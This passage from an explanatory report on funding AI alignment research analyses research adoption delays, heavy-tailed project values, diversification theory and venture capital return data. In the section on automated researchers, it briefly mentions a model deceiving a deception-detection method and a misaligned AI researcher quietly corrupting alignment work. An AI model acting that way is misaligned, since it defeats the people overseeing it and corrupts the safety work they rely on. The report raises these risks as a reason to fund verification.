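A third idea came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a system trained to describe natural images with only a few active elements at a time develops elements resembling cells in the visual cortex. In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, used the same principle to break the internal activity of language models into more understandable parts. Anthropic used such parts to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, 29 years after the neuroscience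 paper but only two years after the first use on language models. Olshausen and Field's paper was famous in its own field, so it was not a sleeping beauty, but it found a new use in another field decades later, like many of the papers that Ke and colleagues ranked highest.

A funder can't infer the usual delay from three successful ideas. Ideas that never reached a product have no adoption date, and the measured delay depends on which paper counts as the first. Still, the short delays were for work that AI developers did on their own models. A university grantee would also have to persuade a developer to adopt the result, which adds time that doesn't appear in publication records.

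### AI tools and automated researchers

AI systems may shorten the delays by reading neglected papers, running experiments and writing the code that turns an idea into something a developer can use. If they halved both medians in the example, A would be worth 39 under a three-year deadline and B 26. But the chance of arriving in time depends only on the ratio of the deadline to the median delay, so if AI also halved the time until the deadline, the two effects would cancel and B would keep its lead. AI tools therefore strengthen the case for slow projects only if they speed up alignment research more than the arrival of advanced AI.

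The 2026 evidence mostly concerns AI research in general. METR's estimate of a doubled pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, rests on well-specified tests of capability. Anthropic's ratings, published in September, indicate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier post by the AI Futures forecasters, mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched expert humans on "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Those tasks had checkable answers, which much alignment research lacks, since a method for detecting deception may look successful because the model deceives it well. In the same post, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought it plausible that problems with "epistemics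 and alignment" would hold back the automation of coding. Alignment research may therefore speed up less than other AI research, in which case slow alignment projects would fare worse than the example suggests.

Slow work can also pay off before a short deadline if automated researchers take it over when they appear. In an April 2025 post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argued that a clear statement of the problem, some partial results and a list of failed approaches might be enough for them to finish it. They could also search the whole literature, so finding a neglected paper would no longer depend on a colleague happening to remember it, as it did with Romans's paper.

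In the example, even a 5% chance that automated researchers would finish any project that would otherwise miss the three-year deadline would make A worth slightly more than B. However, this credits the original grant with the full value of the finished work. Researchers good enough to complete A might have come up with it themselves, in which case the grant would only have saved them some time. The handover also relies on systems that developers can trust to do alignment research honestly. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and a misaligned one could misuse or quietly corrupt the work it inherits. A funder who supports slow projects because automated researchers might finish them therefore also has reason to support faster work on checking what those researchers produce, because that work has to be ready before the handover.

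## Theory: spreading bets when the mean is finite but the variance is very large or infinite

A funder who cannot tell in advance which projects will matter still has to decide how many to back. Markowitz's mean-variance analysis weighs expected return against variance, so it requires a trustworthy figure for the variance, which may not be available for research. Most citation studies point to a finite mean, but some tail indices for older papers lie between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite. A lognormal wide enough to match the patent data has a finite variance that is too large to measure. In both cases, spreading money across more projects still steadies the average result, but more slowly than the usual rules of investment imply.

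### A variance that keeps growing

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the underlying variance is infinite, so the variance calculated from a list of past results, which is always finite, does not estimate anything. It also tends to grow with the number of projects n, roughly as n^(2/α − 1). A sample ten times as large typically has a variance about 2.2 times as large when α is 1.5, and about 6.6 times as large when α is 1.1. A foundation that measures risk by this variance and has 300 past grants would therefore tend to rate the same kind of work as riskier than a foundation with 30 would.

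Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot found this pattern in cotton prices. Mandelbrot averaged the squared daily changes in the logarithm of the price over samples of 1 to 1,300 observations. The average did not settle as the samples grew, and he estimated the tail index at about 1.7. Few research funders have 1,300 comparable grants to examine.

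A lognormal distribution with a large σ causes much the same trouble, even though its variance is finite. If the median project is worth 1 and σ is 2, the true variance is about 2,900. About half of that variance comes from projects worth more than about 3,000, and only one project in 32,000 is that good. A foundation with forty projects has about a 1 in 800 chance of having funded one. If its best project is typical of the best of forty, it will calculate a variance of roughly 180. It would need about 37 million projects to bring the standard error of its estimate down to half of the true variance. At σ = 1 it would need only about 450.

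### Good surprises count as risk

Variance also penalizes a result far above the mean as much as one equally far below it. This is a defect for a research funder, and better data would not fix it.

Two hypothetical programmes each fund ten projects. In both, nine projects are worth 2 units. The tenth is worth 6 units in the first programme and 60 in the second. The second programme does at least as well on every project and has a higher average, 7.8 against 2.4, but its variance is also higher, 336 against 1.6. A funder who penalises risk by subtracting a fiftieth of the variance from the average would score the second programme at 1.1 and the first at 2.4, and would move money away from the programme with the breakthrough.

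The economist Paul Samuelson criticised the reasoning behind such scores in 1967. One way to justify them is to assume that an investor's utility, the satisfaction an outcome brings, is a quadratic function of wealth. But a quadratic that rises ever more slowly must eventually fall, so beyond some point more money would make the investor worse off. Samuelson thought the method more defensible when the possible outcomes lie close together, because the mean and variance are then almost all the investor needs to know. The possible outcomes of heavy-tailed projects can lie very far apart.

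If a project could do serious harm, a funder has good reason to worry about a wide spread of outcomes. But the funder cannot tell from the variance alone whether a programme might do great harm or great good.

### Samuelson's case for equal division

Samuelson wanted an argument for diversification that did not depend on means and variances. He proved that a risk-averse investor does best by dividing a fixed sum equally among several independent bets with identical distributions. Risk-averse here means that each extra unit of outcome adds less utility than the one before.

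Suppose a funder divides a budget between two projects with identical prospects. Giving 70% to the first and 30% to the second has the same expected utility as the reverse. An equal split is the average of these two divisions, so its outcome is always halfway between theirs. For a risk-averse funder, the utility of a halfway outcome is at least the average of the utilities at the two ends, so the equal split has at least as high an expected utility as either unequal one.

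An infinite variance alone gives a risk-averse funder no reason to stop diversifying, because this argument does not assume a finite variance. Samuelson's proof did, and he warned that the assumption was important. But his two counterexamples, in which averaging two bets gives no improvement or makes the distribution worse, both have tail indices of 1 or less, so neither has a finite mean. Chen and colleagues later showed that risk-averse investors prefer the more equal division of identical, independent Pareto bets at any tail index.

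However, Chen and colleagues also proved that, for bets with a finite mean, an expected-utility maximiser will always favour spreading only if they are risk-averse, meaning that their utility has this diminishing shape. Spreading cannot raise the chance of passing a threshold at every level, because that would raise the mean, and dividing money among identical bets leaves the mean unchanged.

Samuelson extended the theorem to bets that depend on one another, provided that they do so symmetrically. Without symmetry, equal division may not be best, and the best division may leave some bets out entirely. In his example, two normally distributed investments have the same mean, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1.1. The best division puts everything into the second, because the two move together so closely that adding any of the first raises the total variance. It is always best to put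 some money into a bet that is independent of all the others and has at least as high a mean. For an alignment funder, a project that relies on different assumptions from the rest of the portfolio may therefore be worth including even if its own outcome is very uncertain.

### How fast the average settles

When the variance is finite, the standard deviation of the average result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many projects. The infinite-variance rule comes from stable distributions, a family in which the sum of independent draws from one distribution has the same shape as a single draw, apart from its location and width. The normal distribution is the member with an index of 2, and the others have power-law tails with an index below 2 and therefore infinite variance. As Fama explains, stable distributions are the only shapes that sums of many independent,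 identically distributed quantities can converge to, so they also describe large portfolios of Pareto projects with a tail index below 2.

The sum of n draws from a stable distribution with index α is n^(1/α) times as wide as one draw, so their average is n^(1/α − 1) times as wide. At α = 2 this is the usual 1/√n. To halve the width of the average, a funder has to multiply the number of projects by 2^(α/(α−1)).

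| Distribution of project values | Increase in projects needed to halve the spread | Spread with forty projects, as a share of the spread with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 4 times | 50% |
| Tail index 1.7 | 5 times | 57% |
| Tail index 1.5 | 8 times | 63% |
| Tail index 1.2 | 64 times | 79% |
| Tail index 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 88% |

At a tail index of 1.1, a foundation that moves from ten grants to forty makes its average impact per grant only slightly steadier. These rates hold for large portfolios and are approximations for a few dozen projects.

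A lognormal has finite variance, so quadrupling the number of independent projects halves the standard deviation of their average. But a wide lognormal starts with such a large spread that it still takes many projects to make the average reliable. The standard deviation of the average falls to a fifth of the mean with about 43 projects when σ = 1, and with about 1,340 when σ = 2.

Fama (1965), in *Portfolio Analysis in a Stable Paretian Market*, developed a method for choosing portfolios when variances are infinite and worked out when diversification still makes sense. The width of a stable distribution can replace the standard deviation. Measures that do not square the outcomes, such as the average absolute distance from the mean or the range containing the middle half of the results, also work when α is above 1.

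Width can also measure how concentrated an unequal division is. If wᵢ is the share of the budget that goes to project i, the width of the portfolio is (Σ wᵢ^α)^(1/α) times that of a single project. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) uses this formula for stable distributions. Under the staged plan in the opening example, five projects would end up with 12.5% of the budget each and fifteen with 2.5% each. At α = 1.5, if the first year's results revealed nothing, this portfolio would be about as steady as thirteen equal grants. The foundation would need better selection to make up for losing much of the steadiness of forty equal grants.

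### Where spreading stops helping

Economists often measure a portfolio's risk by its value at risk, the loss it exceeds with only a small chosen probability, such as 1%. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, found that spreading bets lowers value at risk when tails are moderately heavy but raises it when they are extremely heavy. The dividing line is a tail index of 1, where the mean becomes infinite.

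Under a heavy-tailed distribution with tail index α, an extremely high average almost always comes from a single project, so for the average of n projects to exceed a very large value x, one of them has to exceed about nx. If the smallest possible value is 1, the chance of this is about n × (nx)^(−α), or n^(1−α) × x^(−α). When α is above 1, the factor n^(1−α) shrinks as n grows, so spreading the budget makes extreme averages rarer. When α is 1, the number of projects makes no difference, and below 1 spreading makes extreme averages more common. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) also finds a boundary at 1, where it no longer matters whether the holdings are independent or tend to move together.

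Ibragimov's results concern losses, but a research funder would welcome an extreme result if it were a good one. At α = 1.5, moving from ten equal grants to forty halves the chance of an extraordinarily high average, so the funder gives up some spectacular outcomes to avoid some poor ones. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that the funder need not make this trade-off when the mean is infinite, because spreading can then raise the chance of exceeding any threshold, high or low.

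Real outcomes have a maximum size, so a tail index below 1 does not always make diversification harmful. Ibragimov and Walden studied risks with a tail index below 1 and a limit on their size. Adding more of these risks to a portfolio can make it more dangerous up to a certain number, and safer after that. In one of their calculations, the tail index is 0.85 and danger is measured by the loss exceeded 1% of the time. Splitting the money between two risks was guaranteed to be harmful if the worst possible loss was at least about 2,700 times the 1% loss for a single risk. For 35 risks, it had to be almost 25,000 times as large. They cautioned that their method used rough bounds and that the true thresholds could be much lower. A funder who thinks the infinite-mean models fit research would therefore need a rough idea of the largest possible payoff to know whether a portfolio of forty projects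 behaves as those models predict.

Projects in one field also tend to succeed or fail together. If AI developers abandoned a training method, every project that depended on it could lose most of its value at once. In *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, Ibragimov and Walden found that spreading is still the best policy for portfolios exposed to several common shocks, provided the means are finite and the investor can buy every risk in the model. But making more grants does not protect a funder from a shock that affects all the available projects. The rates in the table above assume independence, so they are optimistic for a funder whose projects share a research agenda.

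### The best of n projects

Steadiness may matter less to a funder than the size of its greatest success. For Pareto projects with a smallest value of 1, the chance that all n fall below x is (1 − x^(−α))^n. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the median of the best result:

(1 − 2^(−1/n))^(−1/α)

At α = 1.5, the average project is worth 3, and the median best result is about 6 for ten projects, 15 for forty and 28 for a hundred. At α = 1.1, the average project is worth 11, and the median best results are about 12, 40 and 92. So at α = 1.1, the best of ten projects is typically only a little better than the true average.

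These figures do not account for the budget. If a foundation with $10 million makes forty grants instead of ten, its typical best project at α = 1.5 would be about 2.5 times as good at equal grant size, but each grant is only a quarter of the size. Suppose impact grows with grant size b as b^β. Cutting the grant to a quarter then divides impact by 4^β, so the forty-grant plan has the better typical best project only if β is below about 0.65. This threshold rises to about 0.9 at α = 1.1, and for large portfolios it approaches 1/α. Heavier tails therefore strengthen the case for small grants when the goal is one great success, but if impact is strictly proportional to money and the mean is finite, a few large grants still do better.

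This comparison counts only the typical best result. A funder with forty grants also has thirty-nine other projects, and how much they add depends on whether the field needs one breakthrough or many separate contributions.

### Why a short track record usually looks too low

A funder might decide whether to continue a programme by averaging its results so far. If the tail is heavy, this average is usually lower than the programme's true mean, because the mean depends on rare successes that most short records do not contain.

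For Pareto projects with α = 1.5, a single project falls below the mean 81% of the time. As the number of projects grows, the chance that their average falls below the mean approaches 1/α, or 67%. At α = 1.1, the chance starts at 93% and only drops towards 91%. The average is still an unbiased estimate of the mean, because the few portfolios that overshoot by a great deal balance the many that fall a little short.

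The table shows what a funder would typically see. Each average is for a portfolio whose best project equals the median best result for its size, and whose other projects have their expected value given that none exceeds the best.

| Projects | Average at α = 1.5 (true mean 3) | Average at α = 1.1 (true mean 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

The shortfall is tolerable at α = 1.5 but could cause a serious mistake at α = 1.1. Suppose a foundation runs one programme with a true mean of 11 and a more predictable one whose projects are each worth 6. After forty grants in each, the first programme's average would typically be 4.4, and the foundation might close it even though its true mean is nearly twice the other's. If one of the forty projects happened to be worth 1,000, the average would be above 25 and the programme would look much better than it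 is. The same approach gives an average of about 5.7 for forty lognormal projects with σ = 2 and a true mean of 7.4, so a finite variance does not remove the problem.

The funder could try to correct for missing successes by estimating the tail index and calculating the mean as α/(α − 1). Clauset and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.17 for an index of 1.1 estimated from forty projects. An index one standard error higher implies a mean of 4.7, and one standard error lower implies an infinite mean. Forty grants therefore provide little information about the programme's long-run value. Evidence from similar programmes elsewhere may be more informative than further analysis of the same forty results.

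### A funder who cares only about expected impact

Under Samuelson's theorem, a risk-averse investor should divide money equally among identical bets. The case for a charitable funder to be risk-averse is less clear. An investor has reason to avoid ruin because losing the last $10,000 hurts more than gaining another $10,000 helps. A foundation that funds a small part of a field's research might value each additional unit of impact equally, whoever produces it. Samuelson noted that the mean dominates the decision when the possible outcomes differ little from one another. A small funder's results may make little difference to a field's total impact, although one exceptional project could be large even relative to the whole field.

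If the funder cares only about expected impact, and impact is proportional to money, spreading the budget across identical bets gains nothing, even when the variance is infinite, as long as the mean is finite. If the funder believes one project has a higher expected impact than the others, the same reasoning favours giving that project the whole budget, which is the rule Markowitz rejected.

A foundation might still reasonably prefer forty small grants to ten large ones to protect its own survival. Its donors might withdraw after a decade without a visible success, for example, and it could then lose the chance to fund later work. Forty small grants are more likely to include a visible success. This argument would carry less weight with a donor who planned to spend everything at once.

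If projects have diminishing returns, even a risk-neutral funder has a reason to spread its budget, because the same money achieves more across several equally promising projects than on one. This gain does not depend on the tail index, provided the mean is finite and each grant is large enough to cover its project's fixed costs.

Spreading a budget can also help by producing information. Heavy tails make a programme's average value slow to estimate, and at a tail index of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many projects. But a funder may learn much sooner that a particular project is going unusually well, which is what it needs to know for follow-on funding. Making many small first grants therefore helps if the funder can recognise the rare standout while there is still money left for that project.

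## Theory: spreading bets when the mean is infinite

When the mean is infinite, diversification fails for losses, such as an insurer's earthquake claims. For gains, which are mostly what a research funder hopes for, the same mathematics strengthens the case for diversification. Economists often say that diversification fails when the mean is infinite, and Chen and Wang credit an early version of this observation to Fama and Miller in 1972.

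Several samples of patent royalties and start-up returns had tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite mean, although a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, may fit the data better. A funder who uses those samples as a guide to research needs theorems that don't assume a finite mean.

### Two projects with a tail index of 1

Suppose two independent projects follow the same Pareto distribution, with a tail index of 1 and a smallest value of 1 unit. A single project has a 1 in 10 chance of being worth more than 10 units. If a funder splits its budget equally between the two, its result is the average of their values, which exceeds 10 when the values add up to more than 20. The chance that they add up to more than s is

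1/(s − 1) + ∫ du / (u²(s − u)), with u running from 1 to s − 1.

The first term is the chance that the second project is worth more than s − 1, which is enough by itself because the first project is worth at least 1. The integral covers the cases in which the second project is worth a smaller amount u and the first is worth more than s − u. Together they simplify to

2/s + 2 ln(s − 1)/s².

At s = 20 this is 2/20 + 2 ln(19)/400, or about 11.5%, compared with 10% for the single project. The first term equals the single project's probability at every s, and the second is positive for every s above 2, so the split is better at every threshold above the minimum.

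| Average value exceeds | One project | Two projects, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 50% | 64% |
| 5 units | 20% | 24% |
| 10 units | 10% | 11.5% |
| 100 units | 1% | 1.03% |

If the funder splits the budget equally between two projects, one project can raise the average to 10 by itself only if it is worth at least 19. A value that high is about half as likely as a value of at least 10, but the funder has two chances to get one. The probability that at least one of the two projects reaches 19 is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%. The other 1.2 percentage points come from pairs such as 12 and 9, where neither project is enough alone.

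Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, explain the effect in the same way for insurers. Pooling makes payouts smaller but more frequent, and when the mean is infinite the extra frequency matters more. With a tail index of 0.5, doubling the value a project must reach divides its chance of success by only 1.4, and having a second project more than compensates. The chance of an average above 10 rises from 32% for one project to 44% for two. With a tail index of 1.5, the chance of success falls faster, and a second project doesn't compensate at high thresholds.

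### The theorems

Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that a weighted average of independent, identically distributed Pareto projects with a tail index of 1 or less has first-order stochastic dominance over a single project, which means that it has at least as high a chance of exceeding any given threshold. This holds for any number of projects and any division of the budget.

Their proof starts with two projects and a tail index of 1, separates the cases much as above, and then adds one project at a time. For smaller indices, it raises Pareto values with an index of 1 to a power above 1, which gives Pareto values with a lower index. At an index of 0.5, for instance, every value is the square of a value from the index-1 distribution. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the original values' average, so spreading keeps its advantage at smaller indices.

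This theorem compares a spread portfolio only with a single project. Chen, Hu and colleagues extended it to any two portfolios in which one is more even than the other, meaning that its largest grant, its two largest combined, its three largest and so on never take a greater share of the budget than the other's. The more even portfolio dominates, so equal shares are best. In the two-project example, an 80/20 split has an 11.0% chance of an average above 10, compared with 10% for one project and 11.5% for an equal split.

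The median of a portfolio's average impact keeps rising as the portfolio grows. At a tail index of 1, it is 2 units for one project, about 4.0 for ten equal grants and about 5.4 for forty. Each further doubling of the number of grants adds roughly 0.7 units, without limit. In a finite-mean model, the median stays close to the mean once the portfolio is large enough.

The extended theorem also implies that, if the first year's results reveal nothing, twenty equal grants have a better chance of passing any given threshold than the staged plan's five large and fifteen small ones, because they divide the budget more evenly. The theorem does not rank the staged plan against ten equal grants, because the staged plan's five largest grants take a greater share of the budget (62.5% against 50%) but its ten largest take a smaller one (75% against 100%).

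### Why the attitude to risk does not matter

When the mean is finite, only a risk-averse funder always prefers to spread identical bets. Chen, Hu and colleagues point out that under their infinite-mean model, any funder who prefers more impact to less should spread the budget equally, even one who enjoys gambling. The theorem also helps a funder who cares only about expected impact. Every division of the budget has an infinite expected value, so this funder can use stochastic dominance to rank the options instead.

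Chen, Hu and colleagues also allow for a cost of holding the portfolio, and equal shares remain best as long as this cost does not rise when the portfolio becomes more even. Grant-making often breaks this condition, because a foundation has to assess and monitor every project it funds. At a tail index of 1, moving from forty grants to eighty raises the median result by about 13%. If administering the extra grants used up more than about a tenth of the budget, the median would fall.

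They suggest that their theorem can explain why venture capital firms, which are not obviously risk-averse, invest in many start-ups. This is possible, but they offer no data on venture returns. A firm would also invest in many start-ups if each could use only a limited amount of money, whatever the tail index.

### Losses and harmful projects

The conclusion reverses for losses, because spreading them raises the chance of losing more than any given amount. An insurer that covers half of each of two risks in the example has an 11.5% chance of losing more than 10 units, compared with 10% if it covers one risk in full. Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean Pareto distributions in decision making*, concludes that large insurers should not share catastrophic losses with one another, and notes that the opposite holds for gains such as those from entrepreneurship.

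Even for losses, the theorem does not settle the choice for every decision-maker. A risk-averse person who judges options by expected utility would give both portfolios a utility of minus infinity, and so could not rank them. Chen and Wang propose comparing the portfolios' distributions percentile by percentile instead, and by that measure the single risk is better.

A research project can do harm as well as good. If the harm has a tail index of 1 or less and is proportional to the grant, the theorem supports concentrating all exposure to harm in one project. A funder should still spread its money across projects whose extreme outcomes are all good.

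Rather than concentrate its grants, though, a funder can do better by turning down dangerous projects or paying for precautions such as a security review before publication. The theorem takes the total exposure as fixed, as it is for an insurer who has already sold the policies. Splitting the budget into more grants may also create more chances of harm without making each harm smaller, since a small team can publish a dangerous method as easily as a large one.

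When projects have heavy tails on both sides, neither spreading the budget nor concentrating it is better at every threshold. If outcomes follow a symmetric stable distribution with no finite mean, spreading raises the chance of both very good and very bad averages. At a tail index of 0.8, the distribution of the average is about 1.4 times as wide for forty projects as for ten. A funder who fears the bad outcomes more than it values the good ones would have a reason to make fewer grants.

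### When the theorems apply

Spreading leaves a finite mean unchanged, so no distribution with a finite mean can produce this kind of dominance. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that for identically distributed projects with a finite mean, a spread portfolio can dominate a single project only if all the projects always have exactly the same value. Wang points out that with an infinite-mean Pareto distribution, four identically distributed quantities can depend on one another so that one pair always has a smaller sum than the other.

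An infinite mean does not guarantee that an average of several bets dominates a single one. The St. Petersburg lottery pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected payoff is infinite. Its tail resembles a Pareto distribution with an index of 1, but its payoffs come in steps. An average of two such lotteries dominates a single one, but Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that an average of three does not. The average of three has a 76.2% chance of falling below 8, compared with 75% for one lottery. The difference is small, but it shows that dominance depends on the distribution's shape as well as its mean.

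Several extensions bring the theorems closer to research:

- Most projects may produce nothing. Chen, Hu and colleagues let each project succeed with the same small probability, with a Pareto value if it does. The more even portfolio still dominates, even if the projects' chances of success depend on one another.
- Real values may follow a power law only above some cut-off. The more even portfolio then still has a better chance of exceeding every threshold above the cut-off, but the theorem does not cover lower ones.
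- Projects may compete. In an innovation race, one team's success makes the others' less likely. Chen, Embrechts and Wang showed that a spread portfolio still beats a single project under a form of negative dependence that includes some such cases. Whether the more even of two spread portfolios also dominates is an open question.
- Projects may rise and fall together. Chen, Hu and colleagues proved their result for one model in which a common random factor raises or lowers the value of every project. If the projects moved together perfectly, spreading would make no difference.

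The last result covers only one pattern of positive dependence. An alignment funder whose projects all rely on the same training method can't assume that its portfolio follows that pattern.

### Projects that differ

The theorems for identical projects describe a funder who cannot tell the projects apart. Suppose instead that the funder knows one of the two projects in the first example is worth k times as much as the other at every level of luck. Splitting the budget equally then gives a better chance of an average above 10 than putting everything into the better project if k is below about 1.4, and a worse chance if k is higher. For an average above 100, the threshold falls to about 1.06. A funder aiming for very large successes therefore needs only a slight advantage in selection to justify concentrating its budget, provided that the advantage is real.

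Projects may also have different tail indices. Chen, Hu and colleagues proved that if the lighter-tailed project has the larger share, moving money to the heavier-tailed one until the shares are equal raises the chance of passing any given threshold. They did not prove how far beyond equal shares the funder should go. When they simulated two projects with indices of 0.15 and 0.75, and the heavier-tailed project had the larger share, making the shares more even did not seem to raise the chance at every threshold.

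The table shows two projects, each with a smallest value of 1. One has a tail index of 1, and the other has a heavier tail with an index of 0.5.

| Plan | Chance of a result above 2 | Chance of a result above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the lighter-tailed project | 50% | 1% |
| Everything in the heavier-tailed project | 71% | 10% |
| One project drawn at random | 60% | 5.5% |
| Equal shares | 78% | 7.7% |

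An equal split beats funding only the lighter-tailed project at both thresholds. It beats funding only the heavier-tailed project at 2 but does worse at 100. The best division depends on the funder's target, with more money going to the heavier-tailed project as the target rises.

Vincent's "one-basket theorem" compares the last two plans in the table, a spread portfolio and a draw that puts the whole budget into one project, where each project's chance of selection equals its share in the portfolio. The projects need not be identical. The spread portfolio dominates if each project, when cut to any fraction of its size, keeps at least that fraction of its chance of exceeding any given value. For example, a project at half size must keep at least half its chance. Every Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less meets this condition, and no project that meets it has a finite mean, except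 one that is always worthless.

In this model, a funder who cannot choose between an ambitious project and a modest one therefore does better to fund both than to pick one at random. But the theorem compares spreading only with a random choice, so it is not a reason to spread if the funder can identify the better project.

Vincent also shows that the condition can hold for some divisions of a budget and fail for others. He rounded Pareto values with an index of 1 down to whole numbers. Equal shares still dominate a single project for any number of projects, but a 10/90 division between two projects does not. The 10/90 division has a 46% chance of exceeding 1.9, compared with 50% for a single project. He found that spreading raises, or at least does not lower, the chance of passing sufficiently low thresholds even when the mean is finite. When the mean is infinite, this can be true of every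 threshold.

### A limit on value

No alignment project can be worth more than removing all of the danger it addresses. Its value is therefore bounded, and an infinite mean can only be an approximation over some range. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models even though the world's money is finite, arguing that these models often fit the data better and that imposing a cap can give misleading results.

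The strict theorem fails when project values are capped, because any capped distribution has a finite mean. Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that a weaker version still holds. If no project can be worth more than c units, the more even of two portfolios is at least as likely as the other to exceed any threshold up to c times the smallest share in the less even one. The cap makes no difference below that level, because a single project at the cap would already lift either portfolio's average past the threshold.

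With a cap of 1,000 units, an equal split therefore does at least as well as an 80/20 division at every threshold up to 200. The same reasoning applies to forty equal grants compared with ten. A project at the cap adds 25 units to the average of the forty grants, so they do at least as well as ten at every threshold up to 25. At a tail index of 1, only about one portfolio in twenty has an average above 25.

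The advantage reverses near the cap. A single project has a 0.11% chance of being worth more than 900 units. Two projects with equal shares can average more than 900 only if both are worth more than 800, and the chance of that is below 0.0002%.

A cap makes the mean finite, so if impact is proportional to money, a funder who cares only about expected impact is again indifferent between spreading the budget and concentrating it. Spreading raises the typical result but gives up some chance of an extreme one. With a cap of a million units and a tail index of 1, about 73% of a project's expected value comes from the chance that it is worth more than 58 units, the median value of the best project among forty. A foundation with forty grants would usually see only a small part of the value that its expected impact depends on.

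## Venture capital data: how unequal are returns, and how many bets are enough?

The theorem that favours spreading money at every threshold applies only when the tail index is 1 or less, and investors often cite venture capital as a field where it is. Venture investors also learn what most of their bets were worth as a multiple of cost. For example, a stake bought for $1 million and sold for $5 million returned 5x. These multiples are very unequal in every dataset, but some datasets suggest a tail index above 1 and others suggest one below 1.

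### Returns on single investments

The best-documented sample comes from the European Investment Fund (EIF), a public body that invests in venture funds. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017), an EIF study, covers 3,592 investments that EIF-backed funds made in young companies between 1996 and 2015. The funds had to report every outcome to the EIF, so failures were less likely to be missing than in a voluntary survey. The funds had sold or written off 2,065 of the investments.

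About 70% of these exits returned less than they cost. The 4% that returned more than 5x brought in almost half of all proceeds. Weighted by the amount invested, the median exit returned 0.12x and the average 1.16x, after inflation and before the funds' fees. If that 4% also received about 4% of the money invested, the other exits together returned roughly 0.6x.

Prencipe fitted the tail with the procedure of Clauset and colleagues and estimated a density exponent of 2.45 (standard error 0.09) for exits above 2.35x. The tail index is therefore 1.45, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law (p = 0.915), but fewer than 300 exits lay in the tail, too few to show that a power law fitted better than a lognormal.

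*Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in other firms' venture funds. About 6% of the investments those funds had made since 1985 produced about 60% of the total returns. These winners received 4.5% of the money invested, so each dollar in the other 94% of investments earned only about 0.42 times the overall average. Those other investments would have recovered their cost only if the overall average was at least 2.4x. The best funds lost money on more of their investments than good funds did, but their investments that returned over 10x averaged almost 70x, compared with around 20x at good funds.

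Dixon gave no tail index. If returns followed a Pareto distribution over their whole range, 6% of investments producing 60% of the total would imply an index of about 1.2. This estimate is rough because some investments return nothing, which a Pareto distribution does not allow, and because the same calculation gives 1.3 for the European data, where the fitted index is 1.45. Dixon wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with an interest in persuading its backers that frequent losses are compatible with excellent results. Horsley Bridge chose the funds it invested in, so its figures may not describe the whole industry.

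The lowest indices come from *Power Laws in Venture*, a blog post by the venture investor Jerry Neumann, who collected density exponents from several sources. Subtracting 1 gives a tail index of 0.88 for data from Correlation Ventures, 0.80 for North American angel investors (individuals who back start-ups with their own money) and 0.97 for British ones. Neumann calculated these three from summary charts and estimated his error at 0.1 to 0.2, so they don't clearly show that the mean is infinite. He also listed the two start-up samples that Scherer and colleagues analysed, with indices just below 1.

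| Data | Sample | Tail index | Failures and unsold holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Investment Fund | 2,065 exits, 1996–2015 | 1.45 | Includes write-offs, omits 1,527 investments still held |
| Horsley Bridge | Hundreds of funds, from 1985 | About 1.2 (implied) | Includes losses; treatment of unsold holdings not stated |
| Correlation Ventures, Neumann's fit | Over 21,000 investments, 2004–2013 | 0.88 | Fit applies only to multiples above 1x |
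| Model based on several samples | Correlation Ventures, AngelList, Horsley Bridge and private data | 1.05 | Sets a minimum return of 0.35x |

The last row comes from *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023), which proposed the model and then criticised it. The model assumes a minimum return of 0.35x, but most losing investments return nothing. It also sets no maximum, although the largest returns of the past two decades ran from 50x to 1,000x by that paper's count. Because the index is so close to 1, the average return depends heavily on the maximum. The formula gives an average of 7.35x with no maximum, about 2.7x with a maximum of 1,000x, and 1.9x with a maximum of 50x.

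Neumann proposed a simple mechanism for such tails. If every successful company grows at a continuous rate g, and its investors have a constant chance of selling at each moment, with an average wait of i years, then the multiples follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1/(g × i). With growth of 26% a year and an average wait of four years, the index is 0.96. In this model, seed investments, which are usually a company's first outside funding, may have heavier tails than later ones because investors hold them for longer. But real companies grow more slowly as they get larger, which would thin the far tail.

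### Failures and companies not yet sold

The European figures omit 43% of the investments because the funds still held them. Write-offs took 4.9 years on average and profitable sales 5.1, so failures were not recorded much sooner than successes. Still, the unsold companies may have included a few very large successes. Counting only completed sales also makes the data old. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, makes this criticism of the data firm PitchBook's analysis of expensive seed rounds, which used only realised exits.

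The alternative is to count unsold companies at their latest valuation, but that is an estimate, and the value can disappear before anyone receives cash. Even when shares trade publicly, returns depend on when the investor sells. Prencipe describes the Italian internet company Tiscali, which returned over 100x to an investor who sold early and about 2.5x to another who sold 18 months later.

Some researchers measure later funding instead of returns. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) scores a start-up by how much its investment grows from one round to the next, and gives it zero if it raises no new round within three years. By this rule, a company that became profitable and needed no more money would count as a total loss.

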